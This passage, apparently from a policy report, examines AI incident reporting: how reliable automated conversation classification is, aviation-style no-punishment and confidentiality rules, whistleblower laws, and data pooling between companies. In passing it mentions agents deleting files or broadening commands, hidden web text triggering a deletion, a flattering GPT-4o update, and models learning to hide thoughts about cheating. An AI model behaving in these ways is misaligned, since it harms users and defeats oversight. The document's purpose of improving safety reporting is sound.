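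The model's descriptions can also exaggerate, because Anthropic instructs it to describe harmful behaviour clearly. It may call ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", or agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Each conversation goes into only one group per question, though about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. A second run on the same data will also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and to use the free-text groups only to see what those categories contain.

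Testing questions on public data catches some of these errors. The Stanford team labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each question, and a small Claude model's answers matched the labels only 56% of the time. The team rewrote the questions until every answer matched. Ten conversations are too few to prove much, since wording that produces the right answer 74% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all ten right. The team also tested the new wording on the same conversations it had used to improve it. In a larger trial, the team changed some scales from five points to six because the model tended to give the middle value.

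WildChat also contains more casual and creative writing than Claude's traffic, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. The 94% accuracy that Tamkin and colleagues measured applies to topics, so it doesn't help here. Anthropic says nobody in that study checked questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt, which matter most for safety. Stanford's 49.7% for friction is best read as a rough estimate.

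METR had a better way to check Claude's answers to its main question, which was how long each coding task would have taken without AI. It compared Claude's estimates with the times developers took on a set of tasks in an earlier study, and found that the two were correlated. The estimates could still all be too high or too low, but a constant error would largely cancel out when METR compares the time saved by one Claude model with the time saved by the next.

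## No-punishment rules

Logs don't record everything that the people around an AI system know. Suppose an engineer switches off a monitor to speed up a test and forgets to switch it back on. An agent deletes a customer's files over the weekend, and nobody notices until Monday. The log shows the deletion and the missing monitor, but not that the monitor slows every test so much that half the team switches it off too. The engineer knows this, but explaining it means admitting the mistake and perhaps losing a bonus or a job.

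A no-punishment rule is a promise that, with stated exceptions, nobody will use a report or data gathered for safety to penalise the person concerned. Airlines and their regulators have written detailed promises of this kind and have some evidence that they work. AI companies and legislators have mostly written a different kind of promise, which would give this engineer little protection.

### Three kinds of protection

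Immunity covers people who report their own mistake. It would let the engineer explain what happened without facing discipline for switching off the monitor.

Protection from retaliation covers people who report someone else's wrongdoing, usually called whistleblowers. If an employee told a regulator that managers leave monitors off to save money, the employer would break the law by sacking the employee for reporting it. The protection covers only the act of reporting, so if the employee had also switched off monitors, the employer could still penalise them for that.

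A safe harbour protects companies or outside researchers who disclose a problem in good faith and under set conditions. A researcher who has to break a company's terms of service to show that the company's AI agent can delete files without permission will want a promise that the company won't sue. The company may want a similar promise from regulators before it tells them that files were lost.

A ban on retaliation is easy to confuse with immunity for people who report their own mistakes, because a company with only the ban can truthfully claim to protect people who raise concerns. Aviation has whistleblower laws, but its reporting systems depend on immunity, since the person who knows most about a mistake is usually the one who made it.

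### What aviation promises

The terms below come from the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA's 2001 flight data rule, the European regulation's article *Protection of the information source*, and *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an entry in the online aviation reference SKYbrary.

| Rule | Who makes the promise | What it promises | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
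| US waiver for reports to ASRS | The FAA | No fine or licence suspension for a violation, if the person reported it to NASA within 10 days of the event, or of when they knew or should have known about it | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, lack of qualification or competence, and anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years |
| US flight data rule, 14 CFR 13.401 | The FAA | No use of data from an approved programme in enforcement against the airline or its employees | Criminal or deliberate acts |
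| EU Regulation 376/2014, Article 16 | Employers and national authorities | No penalty from the employer based on the report, and no proceedings over an inadvertent violation that the authority knows of only from the report | Wilful misconduct, and "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" that is also a profound professional failure and causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety |
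| Danish law of 2001 | The state and employers | No prosecution or discipline over an event reported within 72 hours | Accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse |

The FAA may not use an ASRS report as evidence unless the report concerns a crime or an accident, so the waiver matters when the FAA learns of a violation from another source. Suppose a pilot strays into controlled airspace and reports it to NASA, but a controller has seen the aircraft on radar and told the FAA. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but the pilot avoids the penalty by producing NASA's dated receipt. Because the finding stands, the pilot cannot use the waiver again for five years.

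The FAA first proposed a much weaker flight data rule, which would have given up only "punitive" enforcement and let the agency use the data in "remedial" enforcement. Airlines and pilots' associations replied that this would destroy the programmes, and the FAA dropped the remedial exception. The protection is still conditional. The FAA can withdraw its approval if an airline fails to correct a problem that the data reveals, and the rule does not protect data the airline collects after the withdrawal. The FAA can also use an airline's aggregate figures to decide where to send inspectors, and it may act on any violations they find without using the data as evidence.

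Both American rules restrain only the FAA, so an airline could punish its own pilots without breaking them. The European regulation also restrains employers and protects anyone mentioned in a report. It requires each organisation to consult staff representatives before writing its internal rules, and lets employees complain to the authority if the employer breaks those rules. Britain kept the restriction on employers and its exceptions unchanged when it left the EU.

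For AI, the employer's promise not to punish matters more than the regulator's. Unlike pilots, AI engineers have no licence to lose, so those who make mistakes mainly have to fear punishment by their managers.

### Whether the promises change behaviour

The best-known figures come from Denmark, whose law took effect on 15 August 2001. Danish air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the year after, including 20 in the first 24 hours.

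Naviair, the company that employs the controllers, warns against reading this as a 65-fold increase. In EUROCONTROL's *Report on ATM Incident Reporting Culture* (2005), it explains that the law also required controllers to report many kinds of event for the first time. It suggests comparing only losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, because controllers already had to report these before the law and had faced punishment for them. GAIN Working Group E, part of an international network for sharing aviation safety information, gives figures of 15 such reports in the year before the law and 40 to 50 in the year after. Reports of the most sensitive kind of event therefore roughly tripled.

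Pilots also filed more reports. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an ICAO conference, puts the increase at more than 75%. Reporting stayed high in later years. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) gives an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

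It is much harder to say how much of this was due to immunity. The law made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment at the same time, and anyone who failed to report could be fined. Naviair also briefed every controller and set up a department of investigators who told reporters what they had found. An earlier episode suggests that confidentiality alone has a considerable effect. In 1997, freedom of information law forced the Danish regulator to reveal the contents of reports. According to Christensen, there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

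Under the Danish rules, if a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller gets immunity only by reporting it too, so anyone who suspects that another person or a recording will reveal their mistake has good reason to report it quickly. AI companies could use the same incentive, because an agent's log often guarantees that a mistake will be discovered.

More reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. In Denmark, the reports showed that private aircraft were entering runways without permission, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The regulator began a campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen's figures for these events rise from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fall each year to 9 in 2006. The campaign may have caused the early rise by making pilots more willing to report, but the later fall is probably a real improvement, since the total number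 of reports held up.

Several US airlines lost their reporting programmes when staff stopped believing the promise of no punishment. The programmes were part of the FAA's Aviation Safety Action Program, in which the airline, the union and the agency must all agree to take part. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that pilots' programmes at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008, when they were due for renewal. Delta's had ended in 2006, and the airline did not agree to restore it until January 2009.

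According to Defense Daily, the unions accused the airlines of using the reports to punish pilots who had come forward, which the airlines denied. American had taken part for 14 years, and other airlines had copied its programme. NBC DFW reported that American's pilots' union wanted stronger job protection because, it said, the company was disciplining captains for inadvertent lapses. Whoever was right, the programme failed because of how the employer appeared to be using it, despite the FAA's own restraint.

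Punishment based on recorder data may also make people worse at their jobs. Frank Hankins, a Boeing training captain in China, told an industry seminar that most airlines in mainland China were using quick access recorder (QAR) data to punish pilots for even minor exceedances. In his view, pilots who knew the "QAR police" were watching made poorer judgements (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). For example, a pilot who expects a fine for a firm touchdown may hold the aircraft just above the runway for too long and leave less room to stop. This is weaker evidence than the Danish counts because it is one experienced trainer's opinion about practice in the 2000s.

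Boeing's *Flight Data Monitoring (FDM) Oversight Best Practices* (2025), a paper for an ICAO regional meeting, applies the same concern to regulators. If a regulator demands all of an airline's flight data, including the crews' identities, and searches it for violators, airlines will share less. If the regulator ignores the data, it misses hazards, and a culture may develop in which nobody is accountable. Boeing recommends that regulators and airlines agree on what to measure and on the limits that trigger a report, and suggests that aggregate results may be enough to spot trends. Boeing sells aircraft to these airlines, and the paper offers an argument and a sketched curve but no data. The argument is plausible for AI as well, since companies might keep shorter traces if a regulator had the right to read all of them.

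### Whether immunity protects the careless

A no-punishment rule can look like an amnesty for bad work. If the engineer's mistake had destroyed a hospital's records, many people would think it wrong for the engineer to avoid any penalty by reporting it.

No-punishment rules do not protect the worst conduct. The European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum's *Breaking the Silos* (2024) quotes the EU's legal definition of a "just culture", the usual name for this approach. Under that definition, people are not punished for acts in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

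People who report problems may also face consequences that are not meant as punishment. In Denmark, Naviair can retrain air traffic controllers, limit the positions they work or remove them from duty if a report shows that they are no longer competent. According to SKYbrary, the purpose is to restore competence or to let someone leave the job with dignity. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority conceded, in a statement that EUROCONTROL reprints, that suspending a licence can feel like a punishment even when safety is the only aim. It promised that having reported the event would weigh heavily in the person's favour.

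Punishment also does little to prevent honest mistakes, because people don't choose to make them. EUROCONTROL distinguishes slips and lapses, such as forgetting a step, from violations, in which someone knowingly breaks a rule. Threats can deter violations because they are deliberate. The engineer committed a violation by switching the monitor off and a lapse by forgetting to switch it back on. A fair process would treat the two separately and examine why the team found the monitor unbearable.

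The European authorities lose very little enforcement by granting immunity, because they give up only cases they would not have known about without the report. The ASRS waiver and the Danish law go further and can also protect someone whose mistake was already known from another source. In those cases society gives up a penalty it could have imposed, in the hope that more people will report. The Danish figures suggest, but do not prove, that this trade-off is worthwhile.

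The hardest cases fall between an honest mistake and recklessness. For these, GAIN Working Group E describes a substitution test, in which investigators ask people with similar training and experience whether they would have acted differently, knowing only what the person knew at the time. If they probably would have done the same, blaming the person serves no purpose. For example, an engineer who switched off a monitor would pass the test if half the team also switches it off.

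That result shows both the value of the test and a weakness in it. The test directs attention to the slow monitor, which is what needs fixing, but it could also excuse a team whose normal practice is careless. Airlines can partly guard against this because pilots everywhere train to published standards. AI engineers have few such standards, so a company would need to include people from outside the team in the comparison.

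Organisations also differ on which errors they punish. At the time of GAIN Working Group E's study, New Zealand's regulator used recklessness as its threshold, but the country's aviation law still penalised carelessness. The regulator thought many people hesitated to report because of this mismatch. Alaska Airlines promised most of its staff that it would not normally discipline them for mistakes reported within about 24 hours. It made an exception for a series of errors that showed a general lack of care, and defined a series as more than one. Managers decided whether a second error counted, so an employee who had already reported one could not be sure it was safe to report another. NAV Portugal, which runs Portuguese air traffic control, went further and promised its controllers that they would not be disciplined or lose pay over a safety event.

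### Whistleblower protection at AI companies

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) applies to employees, contractors and interns. It forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Good faith means reasonably believing that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. Examples of safety concerns include gaps in testing, weak monitoring and failures to follow the company's own safety framework. Staff may go to a government agency without telling OpenAI first.

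The policy would protect either the engineer or a colleague from punishment for reporting the missing monitor. But it does not rule out discipline for the reporter's own mistake, and it excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. A manager could therefore give the engineer a lower performance rating for switching off the monitor, and it would be difficult to prove that the report had influenced the rating.

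The engineer has slightly more protection under the definition of misconduct. For AI safety policies, it covers breaches of the law and intentional violations of company policy, so forgetting to restart a monitor would probably not count, but deliberately switching it off might if a policy forbade it. The entry on security is stricter because it lists bypassing access controls without mentioning intent.

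OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct by interviewing people and establishing who broke a rule, which can lead to discipline. For a safety concern, its compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can refer the matter to a committee of the board. The company says this is not a formal investigation. The safety procedure suits an employee who thinks a model is being released too early, but it is less suited to the case of the deleted files. Those deletions resulted from a team's habits, so there was no decision by a senior person for the compliance team to review.

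Staff can also use an anonymous reporting line, which OpenAI (2026) says it opened in April 2024. Anonymity would not help the engineer much if the change history shows who switched off the monitor. Current and former employees must still keep trade secrets confidential, except when making legally protected disclosures.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) added legal protection at the start of 2026 for employees of frontier AI developers whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person within the company if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute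 to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

A customer's deleted files fall far below that threshold, and an engineer who builds agents may not belong to the protected group. California's broader general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law. Under either law, an employer can defend itself by proving that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report, which could include the engineer's own mistake.

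The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. As OpenAI's policy notes, the Directive also covers former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers. It protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, so there are fewer breaches to report for now.

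In the Directive's preamble, the European Union (2019) cites the aviation regulation as an earlier recognition of the value of protecting whistleblowers. That regulation stops an employer from using a pilot's report to punish the pilot for their own inadvertent error. The Directive, by contrast, protects only the act of reporting and leaves responsibility for any other conduct to ordinary law, so the engineer would still have to answer for the monitor.

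All these laws also require the reporter to suspect something fairly serious, such as a breach of the law or a grave danger, and most near misses are neither. If the agent had deleted files that the customer could restore from a backup, there would have been no lawbreaking or other wrongdoing to report. Whistleblower laws are valuable when a company hides a danger, but they were never meant for collecting the small, embarrassing mistakes from which airlines learn most.

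### Safe harbours for researchers and companies

People outside a company may break its rules just by looking for faults. AI companies' terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which a researcher may need in order to test a model thousands of times. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise a March 2025 proposal by 34 authors. Under the proposal, companies would publish rules of engagement for researchers and promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke those rules.

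In return, researchers would send a standard report identifying the system, describing the flaw and how to reproduce it, naming the policy it violates, and estimating how often it occurs. A new coordination centre would pass each report to every company affected, since a flaw in one model often exists in similar ones. Many companies already pay outsiders to report security flaws, and Longpre and Appel want these schemes to cover safety problems too.

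The proposal would help with faults that anyone can reproduce from outside the company. A researcher could show that an agent misreads a request to tidy up folders, but could not discover that a monitor had been off all weekend. A promise not to sue would not necessarily stop a company from closing the researcher's account, so the rules of engagement would need to cover that too. The safe harbour covers only people with no contract to work for the company, so it does not protect the engineer.

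In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend whistleblower protections and, as a separate tool, safe harbours for outside evaluators. They also propose a system for reporting harm. They wrote the report for the state's governor three months before he signed SB 53, which included whistleblower protections but no safe harbour for outside researchers.

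A safe harbour for companies is harder to justify, because the objection about carelessness is much stronger. An individual's mistake is often a lapse, but a company that runs without monitors has usually chosen to save money or time. SAFE, the planned incident exchange, offers companies no such protection. A safe harbour might be acceptable with conditions like those in the FAA's flight data rule, under which an airline can lose its protection if it fails to fix a known hazard. An AI company could accept similar terms, but only if some agency had the power to approve its plan and the staff to check it.

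Protecting the company would not necessarily protect the engineer. A company could disclose the deleted files to a regulator, escape a fine, and then show that it had acted by dismissing the engineer who switched off the monitor. An AI version of the flight data rule would therefore also need a clause like the European one, which restrains the employer.

An AI company could adopt that clause in its own contracts now, promising not to discipline anyone who reports their own mistake within 72 hours and gives an honest account, except in cases of deliberate harm or disregard of an obvious risk. For disputes, EUROCONTROL describes a panel with equal numbers of managers and staff that advises on whether a mistake was honest. But staff would still lack a way to hold the company to its word. The pilots' union at American Airlines could pull out of the programme, and did so publicly. Engineers who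 lost faith in the promise would just stop reporting, and the company might mistake the drop in reports for an improvement in safety.

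## Keeping a reporter's identity secret

Secrecy can protect reporters even if their employer breaks its promise not to punish them, because a manager cannot easily punish a reporter without knowing who it is. Secrecy is harder to arrange at an AI company than at an airline, because the AI company's own records can reveal who wrote a report.

### Named, confidential and anonymous reports

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) review reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They distinguish open reports, which carry the reporter's name, from confidential and anonymous ones.

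| Report | Who knows the author | Follow-up questions | Credibility | Danger to the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Everyone who reads it | Easy | Readers can judge how the author knows | Punishment, if the employer breaks its promise |
| Confidential | Only the recipient | The recipient can ask them | The recipient can check the author's role and vouch for it | A leak, a court order or a good guess |
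| Anonymous | Nobody else | Usually impossible | Depends on the evidence in the report | A good guess |

Fear of identification is one of the main reasons people don't report, and according to Wei and Heim it persists even in anonymous systems. This fear can also affect which kinds of incident they report. Anonymity suits people who had no part in causing the incident, such as customers. Staff who helped cause it can use a confidential or named system, but they need extra assurances.

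Confidential reports are usually better than anonymous ones for mistakes and near misses, because someone knows who the reporter is and can ask for missing details. If an engineer switched off a monitor because it slowed every test, an anonymous note saying "the monitor was off" would leave out the reason, which is the most useful part. But an employee who accuses senior managers of hiding a danger may reasonably prefer to tell nobody their name.

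### How NASA handles a report

An ASRS report starts out confidential and becomes anonymous during processing, although NASA promises "complete reporter anonymity" on the form (reproduced in a presentation, NASA, 2021). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the processing steps, and the FAA gives the rules on crimes and accidents.

1. **Receipt.** The reporter files online or by post. A strip at the top of the form holds their name and contact details. NASA stamps the report with the date and time.
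2. **Screening.** Two analysts read the report within five working days. NASA refers crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names still attached. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA sends out an alert without identifying details.
3. **Matching.** Analysts combine reports about the same event into one record.
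4. **Call-back.** An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something.
5. **Return of the strip.** NASA sends the strip back as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
6. **Removal of details.** Analysts delete or generalise anything else that could identify the reporter or other people involved.
7. **Publication.** After a final check, the report enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

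Only some reports go through every step. AOPA put the share that reaches the public database at about 7%.

Once NASA has returned the identification strip to the reporter, it has no name to leak or give to a court, but its analysts can no longer ask the reporter anything. NASA tells people on the form not to use it for crimes or accidents, because it would have to pass their names on. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

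Removing details requires knowledge of the job. NASA's analysts, who have at least ten years' experience, decide case by case what to cut while preserving the safety lesson (NASA, 2021). NASA's *Confidentiality*, a page about its similar system for railways, gives the example of a train that entered a 30 mph zone at 32 mph because the driver misjudged the braking distance. The edited version replaces the train number, the stations and both speeds with letters, but keeps the cause and adds that the train was 2 mph too fast.

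A large volume of reports also makes it harder to identify who wrote each one. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 106,087 reports in 2023, about 408 per working day, and many pilots could have written a typical one.

### What the gatekeeper may do

Flight data is recorded automatically, but an airline's gatekeeper can look up who was flying and ask the crew about a worrying manoeuvre. The gatekeeper then gives the monitoring team the explanation without the crew's names. Under the FAA guide, the gatekeeper is also responsible for securing the data that identifies crews.

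The gatekeeper should have no power over the crew's careers. NBAA, the American business aviation association, advises against giving the role to any manager who can hire, fire or discipline staff. The UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* allows an outside broker to contact crews if both staff and management accept the broker.

A gatekeeper cannot promise complete secrecy. The British guidance lets an airline lift confidentiality for gross negligence or a significant continuing safety concern. NBAA lists other possible exceptions, including drug use, crime and accidents. The exceptions should be written down before anyone collects data, so that a manager cannot invent one after seeing data from an embarrassing flight.

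Other records can also reveal identities that the gatekeeper keeps secret. Many aircraft broadcast their position, and anyone with a receiver can record it. A manager could identify the pilots by comparing those recordings with the crew roster. An article in HindSight, a EUROCONTROL magazine, argues that public tracking data should be protected as strongly as the airline's own recordings, and that union contracts should cover every device that records or transmits.

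### Six people and one trace

AI companies have a similar problem with their own access records. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files while its monitor is off. Six employees are allowed to open the trace: three engineers, two safety reviewers and a product manager. One of the reviewers reads it and reports that the team often switches monitors off. The company's safety office removes the reviewer's name from the report and forwards the rest to the team's manager.

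| What the manager learns | Possible authors |
|---|---|
| Which run the report is about | 6 |
| The author is a safety reviewer | 2 |
| The author sent the report at 9.40 on Tuesday evening, when only one reviewer was working | 1 |

The manager may be able to identify the author without the job title or the time, because the company's access records show who opened the trace. If only one of the six had opened it before the report arrived, the manager knows who wrote the report.

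Companies have good reasons to keep these records. Anthropic's unalterable access log, for example, helps protect users from curious employees, but it would also make it easy to identify an employee who reported what they had read.

The reporter may not be safe even if the manager cannot narrow the list to one person. A manager deciding which of two reviewers to promote might reject one on suspicion alone. The manager might also guess wrong and punish a colleague who reported nothing.

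### Making the reporter harder to find

An outside body could receive the reports, as NASA does for pilots. The body should have no power over the staff and should tell the company about the problem without identifying the run. In the example, it could say that teams are switching off monitors because they slow down tests. The company could confirm this from its own change history.

Independence does not guarantee that companies will take part. NASA's railway reporting system follows nearly the same steps as ASRS, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022. Some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

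The outside body could also release reports in batches. Suppose it sends the company one undated summary each quarter, covering problems that appeared in 30 traces. If 45 employees opened at least one of those traces, the manager has 45 possible reporters instead of one. But a hazard could go uncorrected for three months. The body would have to send urgent warnings immediately, as NASA does, and the people who reported those hazards would have less protection.

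Less specific details also help hide the reporter's identity. The summary could say "an employee" instead of "a safety reviewer", and "this autumn" instead of "Tuesday evening". But if the monitor slows down only when the agent uses a certain tool, removing the tool's name would hide the cause. NBAA warns airlines against removing flight data that their analysts need to find causes.

Combining several reports into one record makes it harder to tell who supplied which fact. NASA does this mainly to understand events better, but the practice could also protect any reporter who was not the only witness.

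None of these measures prevents a company from searching its access records for a report's likely author. It could appoint a gatekeeper to approve each search and write down the reason. Security staff would still need access to investigate data theft, and a manager could describe a hunt for a reporter as a search for a leak. The gatekeeper would therefore have to ask for evidence of a leak before approving the search.

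#### Encrypted escrow

Some people will report a problem only if they know they are not alone. An encrypted escrow keeps each report locked until a set number of people have reported the same thing. Callisto, an American non-profit, developed such a system for survivors of sexual assault.

A method called secret sharing can provide the lock. Suppose two reports must match before they can be unlocked. The software assigns each incident a secret straight line, and the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis is the key to the reports. It attaches one point on the line to each report. Someone with only one point learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross the axis at any height. Two points determine the line. If the points are (1, 12) and (3, 26), the line rises by 7 for each step to the right, so it crosses the axis at 5, which is the key. Real systems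 use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents anyone from guessing the key. To require three matching reports, the software would use a curve that takes three points to determine.

Escrow software matches reports only if the reporters identify the problem in the same way. Two people who name different runs would not unlock each other's reports, even if the same fault caused the problem in both runs. If only one person knows about a danger, nobody will ever read the warning, so escrow works better for a habit that half the team knows about, such as switching off monitors, than for a single deletion that one reviewer noticed. Someone at the company could also file a false report to unlock a genuine one, so only an outside body should be able to read unlocked reports.

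### Official channels and court orders

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblowing channel in November 2025. People can report suspected breaches of the Act without giving their names. The Office can send them questions and progress updates through an encrypted mailbox. This removes much of the usual disadvantage of anonymity, provided the reporter logs in again to read the messages.

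The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 require the largest frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting covered concerns. The company must update the reporter every month, so it needs a way to message them without knowing who they are. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least every three months. However, the company also holds the access records that could identify the reporter.

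SB 53 exempts employees' reports to the state from public records requests, but that alone would not stop a court from ordering the state to produce one. Wei and Heim list questions legislators should settle before asking for incident reports, including what power courts have to demand them. They cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from such demands.

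The EU's Whistleblower Directive generally allows only the staff who handle a report to know the reporter's name, unless the reporter agrees to wider disclosure. It makes an exception when the law requires disclosure for an official investigation or court case, for example so that an accused person can defend themselves. The authority must normally warn the reporter first.

In the United States, an FAA order (2003) required other agencies to accept the FAA's confidentiality rules in writing before they could receive protected flight data from an airline's programme.

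A recipient that destroys names promptly, as NASA does, has the least to hand over. It must do this routinely, because a court can order it to stop deleting records once a lawsuit begins, as one did with OpenAI's chat logs. Even then, a customer suing over deleted files might learn the reporter's name by demanding the company's access records and trying to question all six employees under oath.

### Reports from the public

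Customers far outnumber employees and usually risk less by reporting a fault. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which anyone affected by an AI product can report a bad experience. An administrator combines the reports over time and acts when they form a worrying pattern. The administrator could be the developer, a business customer such as a hospital, or an outside body.

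Informal reporting of this kind already works sometimes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, about a week after people began complaining on social media. But the flattery affected many users and produced funny screenshots. Dai and colleagues argue that faults that affect fewer people, or are less entertaining to post about, could easily go unnoticed.

Dai and colleagues contrast two American government systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to reply, but the researchers know of no enforcement or legislation prompted by patterns across the complaints. The vaccine reporting system is used to find side effects that people report more often than expected. Analysis of its reports helped show that the higher risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men.

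A high number of reports can also mean that some people are readier to complain. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans, and 20% of applicants belong to a certain group. If the AI treats everyone equally but members of this group are twice as likely to report a problem, they will file 33% of the reports. An analyst who thinks a twofold difference is plausible should suspect discrimination only if the group's share is clearly above 33%. One method that Dai and colleagues discuss includes such an assumption.

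Coordinated false reports could defeat that safeguard. If the bank has 300 genuine reports, 60 of them from the group, adding 100 false reports attributed to the group would raise its share from 20% to 40%. Dai and colleagues accept that bias or manipulation could make reports unusable. They suggest checking a sample against other evidence, or paying for reports that turn out to be correct, though payment may create bad incentives. How well these measures work has yet to be tested in a real system.

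AI developers can use logs to confirm that a reported conversation took place and that 100 reports did not all come from a handful of new accounts. These checks require a link between the report and the account, so they suit confidential reports better than anonymous ones. A program could run the checks and remove the account details before any analyst reads the report. An outside administrator would need the developer's help to run them.

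A genuine conversation can still give a false impression of how common a problem is. Some users deliberately provoked GPT-4o into giving alarming answers. Their examples showed that the model could give such answers, but not how often it did in ordinary use.

Where people can report a problem also affects who learns of it. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported problems with products. Of these consumers, 81% had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. A patient whose booking agent cancels the wrong appointment will therefore probably tell the clinic, and the model's developer will hear about it only if the clinic passes the report on.

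## Sharing findings between competing companies

If the clinic does pass the report on, the developer may find out why its booking agents cancel the wrong appointments. Clinics that use a rival's model may have the same fault and never hear about it. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* notes that reporting a flaw to one developer does nothing to speed up a report to another. Airlines had the same problem in 1974, when a crew narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles and their airline warned only its own pilots.

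Knowing the general pattern of a failure is often enough for a rival to prevent it. An outside assessor needs detailed evidence to check that a company is safe, but only a few people have to see that evidence.

### Why companies keep findings to themselves

Suppose an AI company discovers that its coding agent tries a broader command whenever a narrow one fails, and that the agent has deleted a bank's files this way. Every other developer could learn from the log of the incident, but the company has good reasons to hide it.

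The agent's written reasoning gives clues to how the developer trained it to plan and check its work. A rival with enough traces could train its own model to imitate them (distillation). If the agent runs on an unreleased model, the trace also shows what the company's next product can do. The bank's instructions may describe an unannounced service. If hidden text on a web page triggered the deletion, anybody who reads the trace can copy the attack.

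Software companies often deal with that last problem by fixing a flaw before they publish it. This is harder with agents. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that agent failures often come from behaviour that varies between runs, so there may be no patch to issue.

Disclosure can also bring lawsuits, and even a company that could afford these costs has little reason to go first. Suppose five developers each find one serious flaw a year. Sharing a flaw costs the finder $2 million in legal risk and lost advantage, and saves each of the other four $1 million. If all five share, each loses $2 million and saves $4 million, for a net gain of $2 million. But a company that keeps quiet while the others share saves $4 million and loses nothing. If all five reason this way, nobody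 shares, and each misses the $2 million gain. A pool can remove the temptation to keep quiet by giving its results only to members that contribute.

Sharing the lesson without the trace also helps. The developer could write one sentence, "the agent may broaden a command after a narrow one fails", and add a test with invented files. That would reveal nothing about the bank and little about the model. When the fault lies in the training, the lesson is harder to separate from what the company wants to keep secret, though companies sometimes publish such findings. OpenAI, for example, has warned that penalising a model's thoughts about cheating can teach it to hide them.

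### How airlines and carmakers pool their data

American airlines share safety data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme, which began in 2007. More than 40 airlines contribute flight data and staff safety reports, and the FAA adds air traffic records. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, holds the airlines' data and does the analysis.

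An airline can compare its figures with the average for all members but cannot see any other airline's figures. Suppose 3% of its approaches to one airport are unstable. If the average there is also 3%, the airport's layout or procedures are probably the cause. If the average is 1%, the airline should look at its own training. The FAA sees combined results, and its inspectors cannot look up a particular airline in the pooled data. Members may not use the data for enforcement or to gain a commercial advantage. A board with members from government and industry approves the studies.

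Carmakers have a similar arrangement, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which they formed with the US road safety regulator in 2018. MITRE holds the data here too. The carmakers know which safety equipment they fitted to each car but do not have a full record of crashes, and police crash reports seldom show what equipment a car had. MITRE matches the two sets of records using each car's identification number.

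In November 2022 the partnership published results from matching data on 47 million vehicles from eight carmakers with police reports from 13 states. Cars with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were 49% less likely to run into the back of another vehicle. A single carmaker could have studied its own models, but it would have had far fewer crashes to analyse and could not have shown that the benefit held across the industry.

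The published results do not rank the carmakers, so a buyer cannot use them to find the brand with the best brakes. The carmakers probably take part only on this condition, because a company that ranked poorly would have a strong reason to leave. If AI companies pooled their data on the same terms, the results could show that coding agents in general are deleting fewer files, but a bank could not use them to choose which agent to buy.

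#### Keeping the government's copy secret

An airline that gives data to a government agency also risks its release, because journalists, lawyers and competitors can request a copy under US freedom of information law. The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) addressed this risk by creating Part 193 of the federal aviation regulations. Once the FAA designates a type of information as protected, it may release that information only as the rule allows.

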